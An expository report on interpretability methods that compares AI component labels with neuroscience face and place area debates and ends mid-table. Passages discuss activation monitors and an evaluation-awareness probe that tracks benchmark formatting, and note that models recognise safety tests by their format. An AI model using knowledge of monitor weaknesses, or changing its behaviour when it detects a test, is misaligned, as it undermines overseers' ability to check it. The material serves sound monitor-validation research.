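# Telling surface-form detectors apart from abstract concept representations in neural networks

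## What a component responds to and what it represents

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of it consists of labelling parts of a network with concepts, such as deception or step-by-step reasoning. To find these labels, researchers usually run the network on inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, then look for parts that are more active when the concept is present. But the two sets of inputs nearly always differ in other ways too. Texts that share a concept tend to share words, punctuation and layout, so a part that tracks only layout can also be more active when the concept is present. Researchers need further tests to tell these cases apart. Neuroscientists first developed several of these tests to study brain areas that respond to faces and places.

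A unit that is strongly active on step-by-step reasoning and weakly active on ordinary web text may detect only the word "wait", even though "reasoning" is the obvious label for it. Many current models write "wait" often when they reason, usually just before they go back over a step, so a unit that detects nothing else would separate the two kinds of text very well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate the problem. Four short texts show how the unit would respond under each reading.

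| Text | If the unit tracks reasoning | If the unit tracks "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "17 times 6 is 92. Wait, it is 102." | high | high |
| "The ferry leaves at nine." | low | low |
| "17 times 6 is 92. No, too small: it is 102." | high | low |
| "Wait for the green light before you cross." | low | high |

A researcher who collects reasoning traces and web pages gets texts like the ferry sentence and the sum with "wait" in it. Both readings predict the same activity on these texts, so collecting a million more would not show which reading is correct. Only texts like the sum without "wait" and the traffic light example can distinguish the two readings, and someone has to write such texts or search for them.

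Reasoning without "wait" does occur naturally. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through 120 versions of language models. Many reasoning models write it about 3 to 5 times per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it only 4 times in about 2.4 million. That model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, from a base model that did not use the word. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the prompt template held the starting score down. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps" where other models write "wait". A unit that tracks reasoning should be active on both models' solutions, while a "wait" detector should barely react to them.

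Models that do use the word "wait" can also partly do without it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that prevents a model from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words, and reports that the model reasons more efficiently while still performing acceptably.

### The parts of a network that get labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Wait" and "wait" are usually different tokens, so even a detector for a single word has to cover several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer reads the vector at a given position, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this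 running sum the residual stream. The updates come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and from MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time. The numbers the model computes for a given input are called activations. The model uses the final vector to score every token that could come next.

A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP block. At each position it produces a single number, and the block adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. To label a neuron, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and identify what those passages have in common. They now often use another language model for the second step.

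Many neurons did not seem to represent any single thing. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to address this problem. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned units, or features, with only a few active at a time. As Liu and Deng (2026) describe in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes feature values z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and then a reconstruction x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec, where σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. Researchers usually label a feature as they label a neuron,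 from the texts on which it is most active. Liu and Deng call such labels correlational because they describe where the feature occurs but don't show what would change in the model without it.

A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. Its label comes from the training data, so a probe trained to separate exam questions from chat messages gets called a probe for "being tested". A related method, which takes less computation, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions built from different framings of the same concept are far less alike than two built from one framing on separate halves of the items, which is a reason to be cautious about the labels given to both probes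 and directions. The same caution applies to the labels of neurons and SAE features. This report uses "component" to mean a neuron, an SAE feature or a direction.

Researchers can also label a component by changing it and watching the output. Steering adds a direction v to the activations, x′ = x + γv, where γ sets the strength. If the model's answers then become apologetic, researchers label v the apology direction. Ablation switches a component off, and researchers label the component by what the model then fails to do. For an SAE feature, this means setting its value to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the residual stream. Another method starts from the tokens a component promotes. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) ranks 32,768 features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, by how much they raise or lower the score of "wait" tokens, and looks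 for reasoning features among the top 50 and the bottom 50. Because this search selects features by their effect on a surface word, a feature's link to that word is not evidence that it represents anything more.

### Do neurons have one job?

A dispute arose in late 2026 over whether interpreting a network requires SAEs, and the answer affects which component to test. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that single neurons are mostly interpretable. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

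Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token so that prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an explanation in terms of legible neurons may still be very long.

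If neurons are usable, they have an advantage for testing because they belong to the model itself, whereas an SAE feature may owe some of its character to how the SAE was trained. But a neuron with a single job does not necessarily represent a concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose single job is to add the token "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. In Cammarata's example, by contrast, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Nobody could tell from the early passages alone that this neuron would end up responding across different wordings.

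The published checks on neuron labels also leave open whether a neuron represents a concept or responds to a surface cue. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that a judge model given a written description of a neuron can predict whether it will be active in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. But random text rarely contains close look-alikes, so a description that names the concept and one that names the cue could both score well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a harder comparison, between neurons and keyword search. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the neurons respond to more than a list of words, but they could still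 be responding to phrasing or tone.

### Responding, encoding and being used

Surface form is how an input is written or drawn, as opposed to what it means. A surface cue is a property of surface form that tends to accompany a concept. A component is selective for a concept if it responds more strongly to inputs with the concept than to inputs without it, whatever the reason. The reasoning unit and the "wait" unit are both selective for reasoning. A component is invariant if its response stays the same when the surface form changes but the concept does not. Invariance is little use on its own, because a component that gives the same output for every input is also perfectly invariant.

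A surface-form detector is a component whose response can be explained by surface cues alone. A concept representation is a component whose response follows the concept across a stated range of surface forms and stays low for look-alikes that lack the concept. Ma and colleagues similarly require a "genuine reasoning feature" to be active on reasoning, stay low on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and hold steady when the reasoning is reworded. The claim covers only the stated range, so a component that follows reasoning through differently worded algebra solutions can be called a reasoning representation for algebra, but its behaviour on legal argument remains unknown. Many components will fall between the two definitions, for instance by responding strongly to the word "wait" and weakly to a change of mind expressed without it.

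With these terms one can pull apart three claims that the phrase "a reasoning neuron" tends to run together.

1. The component responds to reasoning. It is more active on reasoning than on other text, which is just selectivity.
2. The component encodes reasoning. Its activation carries information about reasoning that the surface cues do not supply, so that one could tell reasoning from other text by it even if both contained "wait" equally often.
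3. The model uses what the component encodes. Later layers take up the information, and the output would change if the information changed.

The "wait" detector responds to reasoning without encoding it. Steering with it may still have impressive effects. As Ma and colleagues point out, it can make the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" may well re-check its work, because it already had that habit. The intervention shows that the model uses the word, but doesn't support the label "reasoning". A network can also encode a property without using it, so that the property is readable from the network's activity but plays no part in its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this for both brains and artificial networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

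The word "feature" blurs this difference. Anthropic (2025) defines features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations", so by definition the model uses every feature. The units that an SAE learns are also called features, but the standard objective trains them only to reconstruct activations sparsely, so whether the model uses a given unit is a separate question.

### Kinds of surface cue

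Surface cues in text differ enough that a control for one kind may do nothing about another.

- Single tokens: "wait" and "hmm" in reasoning, "therefore" in proofs.
- Phrases: "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out" open many written-out solutions, and also the instructions for assembling a bookshelf.
- Punctuation: a question mark closes most exam questions, and blank lines separate the steps of many reasoning traces.
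- Templates and markup: exam questions come with options A to D, and mathematical answers come in LaTeX, a typesetting code, with a box around the result. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing the most active SAE features in a DeepSeek reasoning model consistently disrupted the LaTeX and the boxes, so features that stand out during reasoning can be bound up with its markup.
- Length: in one comparison of benchmark questions with chat messages, the median question ran to 248 characters and the median message to 113, before the researcher matched them.
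- Position: after the training stage at which the open model OLMo-3 picked up "wait", Kou and colleagues found 88.6% of its uses at the start of a sentence. A component that tracks sentence openings would get some credit for "wait", and through it for reasoning.
- Register, meaning tone, formality and dialect: *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a neuron in the small model GPT-2 that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. If a data set took its honest statements from British newspapers and its lies from American ones, this neuron would look like a lie detector.

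Cues also occur together. A multiple-choice question, for example, has a template, a typical length and a formal register. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists both multiple-choice framing and sterile, formal questions among the signs models use to recognise a test.

### What a wrong label costs

A mislabelled component used to be mainly a scientific problem, but developers now want to build monitors on such components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards methods that inspect activations directly, partly because it worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of what the model does. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When the text no longer shows a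 problem, a monitor on the activations may be the only way to detect it, and few people will be able to tell if the monitor is responding to the text's layout rather than its meaning.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a probe meant to detect evaluation that appears to detect benchmark formatting instead. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of being tested and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. The probe separated these two kinds of text almost perfectly. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite ordinary chat requests as benchmark-style questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responded to the template rather than the register.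 Devbunova also used conversational prompts to stand in for casually worded tests, and the probe classified 0% of them as tests. This result is weaker evidence because the prompts were only the opening lines of dialogues from a comprehension benchmark, and it is not obvious that anyone could recognise such a line as part of a test.

The 94.5% figure alone is a serious problem for using this probe as a monitor. The monitor would raise the alarm whenever a student pasted in a multiple-choice homework question. And if developers rewrote their safety tests to look like everyday chat, as they might do to keep a model from recognising them, the monitor could report that the model no longer noticed the tests when only the layout had changed.

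## How brain imaging tested whether its face and place areas respond to faces and places

Devbunova's probe seems to have separated exam questions from chat messages mainly by their layout, and photographs can mislead neuroscientists in the same way. Portraits are mostly smooth and rounded, while pictures of rooms and streets are full of straight edges and fine detail, so a brain area that responds to edges will also separate places from faces. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1990s over whether surface cues like these explain their results. One dispute concerns a brain area that responds to places, and another concerns an electrical response to faces. In both, one side named a specific surface cue and the other checked how much it explained.

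### Finding an area with a localizer

The evidence on places comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels. These changes follow neural activity by a few seconds. A typical voxel is 3 mm wide and combines the activity of very many neurons. The dispute about faces concerns recordings from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. EEG times a response to within milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain it comes from. The response to one picture is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers average the recordings from many pictures and study the peaks of the average.

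To find a candidate area with fMRI, researchers run a localizer, a short scan in which participants see blocks of pictures from different categories. They define the area as the voxels that are more active for one category. BrainFacts' *Science in Progress* describes how Nancy Kanwisher's team repeated a five-minute localizer and kept finding large peaks for faces and small ones for objects in the same voxels. In *Rectilinear Edge Selectivity Is Insufficient to Explain the Category Selectivity*, Bryan, Julian and Epstein (2016) used a more formal procedure. For each participant, they selected the 100 voxels in each hemisphere that most favoured scenes over objects, within a region they had mapped from 42 earlier participants, and then measured those voxels' responses in separate scans.

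Interpretability researchers do something similar when they look for SAE features that are more active on one set of texts than on another. In both cases the procedure establishes selectivity, and a name like "place area" reflects which pictures the researchers compared. Rossion and Jacques, in *The N170*, object to the usual fMRI face localizer because it compares a uniform set of faces with many kinds of object, so the two sets differ in variety as well as content.

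In 1997, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun described the fusiform face area. In 12 of 15 participants, they located a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that was more active for faces than for assorted common objects. They then made further comparisons within that patch, each of which weakens a different rival explanation.

- Faces in pure black and white against the same images scrambled, in five participants. Scrambling keeps the black patches but destroys the face, so the amount of black and white cannot explain a difference.
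- Front views of faces against front views of houses, in the same five. Here both sets contain many examples of one category from one angle, which meets the objection about variety.
- Faces turned to the side, with the hair hidden, against human hands, in another five. Hands are also living and human.
- The same faces and hands again, while participants checked each picture against the one before. The task made them attend to the hands as well.

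The patch responded more strongly to faces in all four comparisons. This is good evidence against the explanations those comparisons tested, but faces also differ from houses and hands in other ways, such as curvature. Bryan and colleagues note that later studies found the area responds more to curved shapes, to higher contrast and to the upper part of the visual field. They add that curved shapes may activate the area because they look a little like faces. Researchers have had the same debate about the place area in more detail.

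### The place area

Epstein and Kanwisher (1998), in *A cortical representation of the local visual environment*, described an area in the parahippocampal cortex, near the fusiform gyrus, that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. They named it the parahippocampal place area, and it appeared in all nine participants, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. They used photographs of rooms to test which features of a scene the area responds to. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as the same rooms furnished, and over twice the response to the furniture alone on a blank background. The response fell when they rearranged a room's surfaces so that the surfaces no longer enclosed a space. They concluded that the area encodes the geometry of the local surroundings.

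The rearranged rooms are the most informative of these controls because they keep the rooms' surfaces but break up their spatial layout. The furniture comparison is weaker because a room fills the whole picture and has long edges where the walls meet the floor, unlike a few chairs on a blank background. An area that responded to large pictures with long, sharp edges would show much the same pattern.

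#### Fine detail

Thirteen years later, a different laboratory accidentally found evidence for an explanation of this sort. In *The “Parahippocampal Place Area” Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies*, Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues (2011) were testing responses to simple computer-drawn shapes and found that a cube activated the place area far more than a sphere did, although neither is a place. The two shapes had the same volume, surface, position and lighting. The result held when the researchers covered both shapes with a noisy texture or with bumps.

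The cube has edges and corners that the sphere lacks, so their images differ in spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is its number of stripes, or cycles, per degree of the visual field. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and shade. High frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges, so an image with only its high frequencies left looks like a faint line drawing.

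Rajimehr and colleagues then filtered photographs of faces to keep only spatial frequencies under 1 cycle per degree, between 1 and 5, or over 5. The place area responded almost twice as strongly to faces with only the highest frequencies as to unfiltered faces, even though participants could still easily see that they were faces. Higher contrast can't explain the increase, because filtering had cut the faces' contrast to about a quarter of the original. The place area also responded more strongly to a black-and-white checkerboard with only its fine detail than to the full checkerboard, which contains the same detail plus lower frequencies, so the low frequencies seem to suppress the response.

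Two further experiments made it less likely that the finding came from odd stimuli. In one, Rajimehr and colleagues ranked 1,148 unfiltered photographs of scenes by the share of their power at high spatial frequencies, then drew eight at random from the top 50 and eight from the bottom 50. The place area responded more to the first group, although every picture showed a scene. In the other, they scanned three macaque monkeys and found a matching area next to the monkeys' largest face area. Changing either the category or the spatial frequency of the pictures reversed which of the two areas was more active. They argue that monkeys are unlikely to have human associations with pictures of rooms, which suggests that the area responds to a simple cue. But monkeys also have to find their way around, and Rajimehr and colleagues suggest that primates may have evolved the bias towards fine detail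 because it helps them see the edges of branches.

These experiments show that fine detail strongly affects the place area, but not that it explains the area's response to places. The paper's one-line summary goes further than the experiments when it describes an area that "responds instead to lower-level 'edge' information". The body of the paper says only that the cue "contributes strongly" to the response, and leaves open whether such cues could eventually explain all of it. One comparison comes close to testing the cue against the category. Faces with only fine detail activated the area about as much as places with their fine detail removed. But Rajimehr and colleagues point out that nobody can say how much fine detail equals how much "placeness", because placeness has no unit.

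#### Right angles

In 2014, Nasr, Echavarria and Tootell proposed a more specific cue, right angles. Tootell had also worked on the cube experiments, and a cube has right angles as well as fine detail. Bryan and colleagues report that Nasr's group found that the place area responds more to pictures with many right angles than to pictures with few, even when the pictures contain only basic shapes. The difference was at least as large as the area's selectivity for scenes. Nasr's group also noticed that many of the pictures that had activated the area in earlier studies were full of right angles, as pictures of rooms and buildings tend to be. They suggested that the place area might be a right-angle area, but they had tested objects and geometric shapes, not natural scenes.

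Bryan and colleagues tested that suggestion, and their study is a good model for testing a surface cue. To measure the right angles in each picture, they built filters in the shape of a right angle, in four sizes and sixteen orientations, applied them to the picture's edges and averaged the results into a single score. They then ran three experiments with 52 different images in each condition. Participants watched for repeated pictures, which kept them paying attention.

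In the first experiment, eight participants saw groups of squares and groups of circles. The place area responded more to the squares, as Nasr's group had found. The effect was clear for large shapes and marginal for small ones (p = 0.07). Without this replication, a reader could have blamed the scanner, the score or the choice of voxels if the later experiments had found no right-angle effect.

For the second experiment, Bryan and colleagues selected photographs from a pool of 377 faces and 543 natural outdoor scenes. They chose faces and scenes with many right angles and others with few, so that the two categories had closely matched right-angle scores at each level. This crossed design varies category and cue independently, which lets a researcher estimate the effect of each. If scenes activate the place area only because they contain more right angles, the difference between its responses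 to scenes and faces should vanish once the scores match. In the eight participants as a group, the difference remained and was very large.

Right angles showed no overall effect. Bryan and colleagues worried that the difference between their high and low groups had been too subtle to notice, so they exaggerated it in the third experiment. They rebuilt half of the photographs out of small square tiles, which add right angles, and half out of small round dots, which remove them. This time the faces had somewhat more right angles than the scenes, so a right-angle detector should have responded more to faces. In 15 participants, the place area still responded far more to scenes.

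| Experiment | Participants | Images with many and few right angles | Effect of right angles in the place area | Scenes compared with faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Squares and circles | Squares higher (F = 7.48, p < 0.05) | Not tested |
| 2 | 8 | Photographs chosen by score | None overall (F = 0.49, p = 0.51) | Scenes higher (F = 153.65, p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 15 | Photographs in square tiles and in round dots | None (F = 0.93, p = 0.35) | Scenes higher (F = 100.19, p < 0.0001) |

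(F compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the variation left over. With no real effect it would usually be near 1.)

In the second experiment, scenes with many right angles produced a *weaker* response than scenes with few. Faces leaned the other way, so the two partly cancelled out in the overall result. Bryan and colleagues tested only for an effect in the direction that the right-angle hypothesis predicts, so they report a p value of 0.99 for the reversal in scenes. A two-sided test would have found it significant at the 1% level. The reversal counts against the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the two groups of scenes differed in some other way that affected the area, a possibility Bryan and colleagues mention.

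They also used early visual cortex, which processes simple properties such as edges and contrast, to check their matching. In the second experiment, early visual cortex also responded more to scenes than to faces (F = 23.33), so the matching had left some simple difference between the categories. In the third experiment it showed no such difference, so the place area can't have inherited its preference for scenes from there. The pattern of activity in early visual cortex did differ between scenes made of tiles and scenes made of dots, so the brain detected the change, even though the change didn't affect how strongly the place area responded.

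To explain why right angles mattered for squares but not for photographs, Bryan and colleagues suggest that a picture of squares looks more like a scene than a picture of circles does, perhaps because squares resemble buildings or rooms. A photograph of a forest is already a scene, whatever its angles, so right angles would add nothing. If they are right, the area responded to right angles because they suggest places. The early result had implied the reverse, that the area responded to places because they contain right angles. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three experiments tests it.

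The score has limits. It measures right angles as they appear in the image, so it can miss those of a table seen from one side, and it covers only four sizes. Because Bryan and colleagues rescaled it within each experiment, we can't tell whether the photographs differed in right angles as much as the squares and circles did. All the scenes in the second experiment were natural ones, such as lakes and forests, so right angles might still matter for streets and offices. Right angles could therefore have some effect in photographs, but these limits give much less support to the claim that they explain the scene preference, which persisted when the faces scored higher than the scenes.

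### The N170 and sets of pictures that are too alike

The second dispute is about a less obvious cue, which is a property of a whole set of pictures and not of any single picture.

About 170 milliseconds after a person sees almost any picture, electrodes at the lower sides of the back of the head record a negative voltage called the N170. It is larger for faces than for other objects. In *The Face-Sensitive N170 Component of the Event-Related Brain Potential*, Eimer (2011) counts more than 200 published studies that used it to investigate how the brain processes faces. Eimer prefers "face-sensitive" to "face-specific" because other objects also produce an N170.

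In April 2007, Thierry, Martin, Downing and Pegna argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that even this difference came from a flaw in the experiments. Researchers tended to compare objects photographed from many angles and at many sizes with faces that were all the same size and looking straight ahead. The faces were therefore more like one another than the objects were. Thierry and colleagues used the term interstimulus perceptual variance for how much the pictures in a set differ from one another.

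The argument depends on how researchers average EEG. Suppose every picture, whether of a face or a car, produces a peak of the same height. If the pictures vary, the peaks arrive at different times, so their average is lower and broader than it would be for similar pictures, whose peaks nearly coincide. Rossion and Jacques simulated this with 100 artificial trials whose peaks they shifted by random amounts. As they raised the largest shift from 5 to 40 and then to 100 milliseconds, the average N170 became smaller, later and wider, although the individual responses were no weaker. So if the car pictures varied more than the face pictures, the average N170 could be larger for faces even if the individual responses to faces and cars were equally strong.

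Thierry and colleagues tested this by varying both the category of the pictures and how much the pictures within each set differed from one another. One experiment used faces and cars, and the other used faces and butterflies. The N170 was larger for faces only when they compared similar faces with varied objects. When both sets were similar, or both varied, they found no difference. Their paper's title states that controlling for this variance "abolishes N170 face selectivity".

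#### The replies

Eight N170 researchers, led by Bentin, replied in the July issue. A blog post from that month, *Faces ARE Really Special, After All* (2007), quotes their letter, in which they call the claim "wrong and misleading". Rossion and Jacques published a longer critique in 2008. The tone was hostile, and the critics had many years of their own N170 research to defend, but their evidence is strong.

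Their first point was that earlier studies had controlled the variance. Bentin's group went back to an experiment with faces, houses, cars and invented objects called "greebles", and estimated how alike the pictures in each set were by correlating them pixel by pixel. The houses were the most alike, yet the N170 was much larger for faces. Eimer adds that another experiment found a much larger N170 for faces than for cars when the two sets had almost the same variance. Rossion and Jacques also showed 20 people faces and cars both from the front and at an angle, which made both sets varied, and the N170 was still larger for faces.

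Turning every face in a set upside down also leaves the pictures exactly as similar to one another as before, so there is no need to measure their similarity. But the N170 is typically larger and about 10 milliseconds later for upside-down faces than for upright ones. Since the two sets have the same variance, the N170 must depend on something besides variance, though this result alone doesn't show that it depends on whether the pictures are of faces.

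The critics also examined why Thierry and colleagues had found no difference. The N170's face effect is strongest at electrodes low on the sides of the head and fades quickly towards the middle and top. Thierry and colleagues had included electrodes near the middle and higher up, where the effect is weak or absent. Their own measurements also did not fit their variance account, which predicts a larger N170 for images that are more alike. According to a supplementary figure in the Bentin group's letter, the faces in the low-variance condition were more alike than the cars, but the cars produced the larger N170.

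Thierry and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Is the N170 sensitive to the human face…?* (2007). The full title is a question, with a mixture of perceptual and conceptual influences as the alternative to faces, so it is more open than the title of their first paper. They also supplied recordings from electrodes at the sides of the head. In Eimer's reading, these show a larger N170 for faces than for cars when the images in both sets varied, which contradicts the original claim.

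#### Where this leaves the N170

Eimer considers the claim "conclusively refuted". That seems right for the strong version, that variance between pictures accounts for the whole face effect. A weaker version remains plausible, and Rossion and Jacques accept it: comparing uniform faces with objects of many shapes, textures and colours may inflate the effect. Researchers who later eliminated this variance still found the face effect, and estimated that variance accounted for 0 to 37% of it.

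Studies also fail to find the face effect more often than Eimer's account suggests. Németh, Kovács and colleagues (2014), in *Phase noise reveals early category-specific modulation of the event-related potentials*, cite five studies that did not find a larger N170 for faces than for cars. In *Dissociating Attention Effects from Categorical Perception with ERP Functional Microstates*, the N170 did not differ significantly between faces and butterflies in 19 participants (F = 1.23), but it was much larger for whichever pictures the participants were looking for. By contrast, *Contrast reversal of the iris and sclera increases the face sensitive N170* reports a strong difference between faces and cars in 16 participants (F = 38.1). The comparison category, the task and the electrodes evidently all matter. The claim that the N170 is larger for faces is therefore less general than it sounds, but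 these results don't revive the claim that variance explains everything.

### The same problem with prompts

Sets of text often differ in variety in this way. A researcher who wants examples of a model being tested may generate 500 exam questions from one template and take 500 ordinary messages from a chat log. The exam questions have the same opening words and layout and nearly the same length, whereas the messages have very little in common.

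This affects the results through averaging, as it did for the N170. Suppose a component is active on only one token in each text, always at strength 10. That token is always the twelfth in the templated questions, but it is equally likely to fall at any of 20 positions in the messages. Averaging the activations at each position gives a peak of 10 for the questions and a flat line at 0.5 for the messages, although the component responds equally strongly to both. Taking the highest activation in each text before averaging gives 10 for both sets. A poor choice of token position, like a poor choice of electrode, can hide a real difference or create a false one.

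Low variety in one set of texts can also inflate a score, even when the averages are sound. A common measure of separation divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the sets. If the averages differ by 1 and each set has a standard deviation of 2, the score is 0.5. Replacing one set with templated texts that have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.2 raises the score to about 0.7, although the component's average response to the concept has not changed.

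The most serious effect is on directions that researchers build by subtracting one average from another. Write the average activation on the templated set as *c* + *t*, where *c* is what the concept adds and *t* is what the template adds. Every text in the set contains the template, so averaging over more texts does nothing to reduce *t*. In the varied set, each text has its own format, and the average contains only a blend of them, *s*. The subtraction gives

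(*c* + *t*) − *s* = *c* + (*t* − *s*),

so the resulting direction contains the template along with the concept, and more data from the same two sources will only make the mixture more precise.

Thierry and colleagues' design suggests how to separate the two, even if one rejects their conclusion. To check whether a component represents "being tested", a researcher would collect four sets of texts: test questions in one template, test questions by many writers, ordinary requests in the same template, and ordinary requests by many writers. Comparing the two templated sets cancels *t*. The researcher should also measure how alike the texts in each set are, for instance by the share of tokens two texts have in common, as Bentin's group did with pixels. Critics faulted Thierry and colleagues for not reporting exactly how similar their pictures were, which left them unable to show that their control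 had worked.

### How far a matched comparison reaches

A component can be biased towards a surface cue and still respond to the concept. The place area responds more to squares than to circles and more to fine detail than to broad shading, but it also responds more to scenes than to faces when both have the same number of right angles. The residual category effect is the difference in response between categories that remains after the measured cues have been matched or accounted for. Bryan and colleagues propose measuring it whenever someone explains an area's selectivity by a simple cue. The same proposal applies to the reasoning unit that is active on "wait". One would compare its activity on reasoning with its activity on other text that uses the word just as often.

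An effect that remains after matching rules out only the cues that were matched. Bryan and colleagues matched right angles, brightness, contrast and the area that the picture covered. They did not match spatial frequency, although Rajimehr and colleagues had shown five years earlier that it strongly affects the same brain region. The scene preference in the second experiment could therefore still be partly due to fine detail. The study very convincingly refutes the right-angle explanation but provides little evidence about the earlier spatial-frequency one. Similarly, balancing two sets of prompts for length does not rule out an effect of punctuation. The comparison with early visual cortex is worth copying for prompts, because it can reveal a remaining difference even when no one has identified the cue behind it.

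The right-angle study's small samples weaken one of its two conclusions much more than the other. Its experiments had eight, eight and fifteen participants, and at most 18 different people took part because many participated more than once. In the first experiment, the difference between squares and circles was about as large as its standard deviation across participants. A standard power calculation shows that an experiment with eight participants would detect an effect of that size only about two times in three. An experiment with fifteen would detect it more than nine times in ten, but would detect an effect half as large only about four times in ten. The study therefore can't exclude a modest effect of right angles in photographs. Sample size matters less for the preference for scenes, which was more than four times its standard deviation in the second experiment, so eight participants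 were enough to establish it.

Larger samples are easy to collect with language models, since a researcher can run 10,000 texts through a model in minutes. But 10,000 texts built from one template sample only one template, just as 10,000 brain scans of one participant would sample only one brain. The researcher needs many formats to learn whether a result holds across formats, and several models to learn whether it holds across models.

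## Listing the surface cues and measuring what they predict alone

Bryan and colleagues could match faces and scenes for right angles because Nasr's group had already proposed right angles as the explanation. A researcher who has just found a feature that is active on harmful requests usually has no such proposal to test, and the harmful texts differ from the others in many incidental ways. The researcher can do much of the work of narrowing these down by measuring the texts, without access to the network.

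### Writing a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and called for falsifiable hypotheses. "This feature represents harm" is barely falsifiable, because someone defending it can answer any counterexample by saying that the text was slightly harmful. A testable version might be that the feature's average activation over the prompt in layer 20 is high for English requests for help in hurting someone, whether they are questions, commands or stories, and low for harmless requests that use violent words or the same sentence patterns.

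Naming the layer and token positions keeps the researcher from switching to another layer when the first gives poor results. Defining the concept lets two people sort the same texts and compare their answers. Stating which kinds of text the claim covers determines which failures count against it. For example, if the claim covers commands but not computer code, only a failure on commands counts. Look-alikes, which resemble examples of the concept but don't express it, matter because a comparison with random text leaves them out.

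It also helps to set the criteria for failure before running the test. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, did this for five probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests. Schwarz tested whether the probes could separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, such as spreading a piece of malware and analysing it. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The criteria included a drop in AUC of more than 0.10 and an error rate above one in five even with a new threshold. Three probes met every criterion for failure, and Schwarz reports the other two as mixed.

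### Measuring the texts

The next step is to measure each candidate cue in both sets of texts and calculate how well that cue alone separates them. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is the average of the share of positive texts that have the cue and the share of negative texts that lack it.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show why it is worth measuring what surface cues predict alone. To find SAE features for good reasoning, they took 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these texts and kept the features that best separated the two groups. The groups formed clean clusters with these features, and the researchers then measured the texts themselves.

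| Cue | High-reward solutions | Low-reward solutions | AUC of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer in a box | 99% | 69% | about 0.65 |
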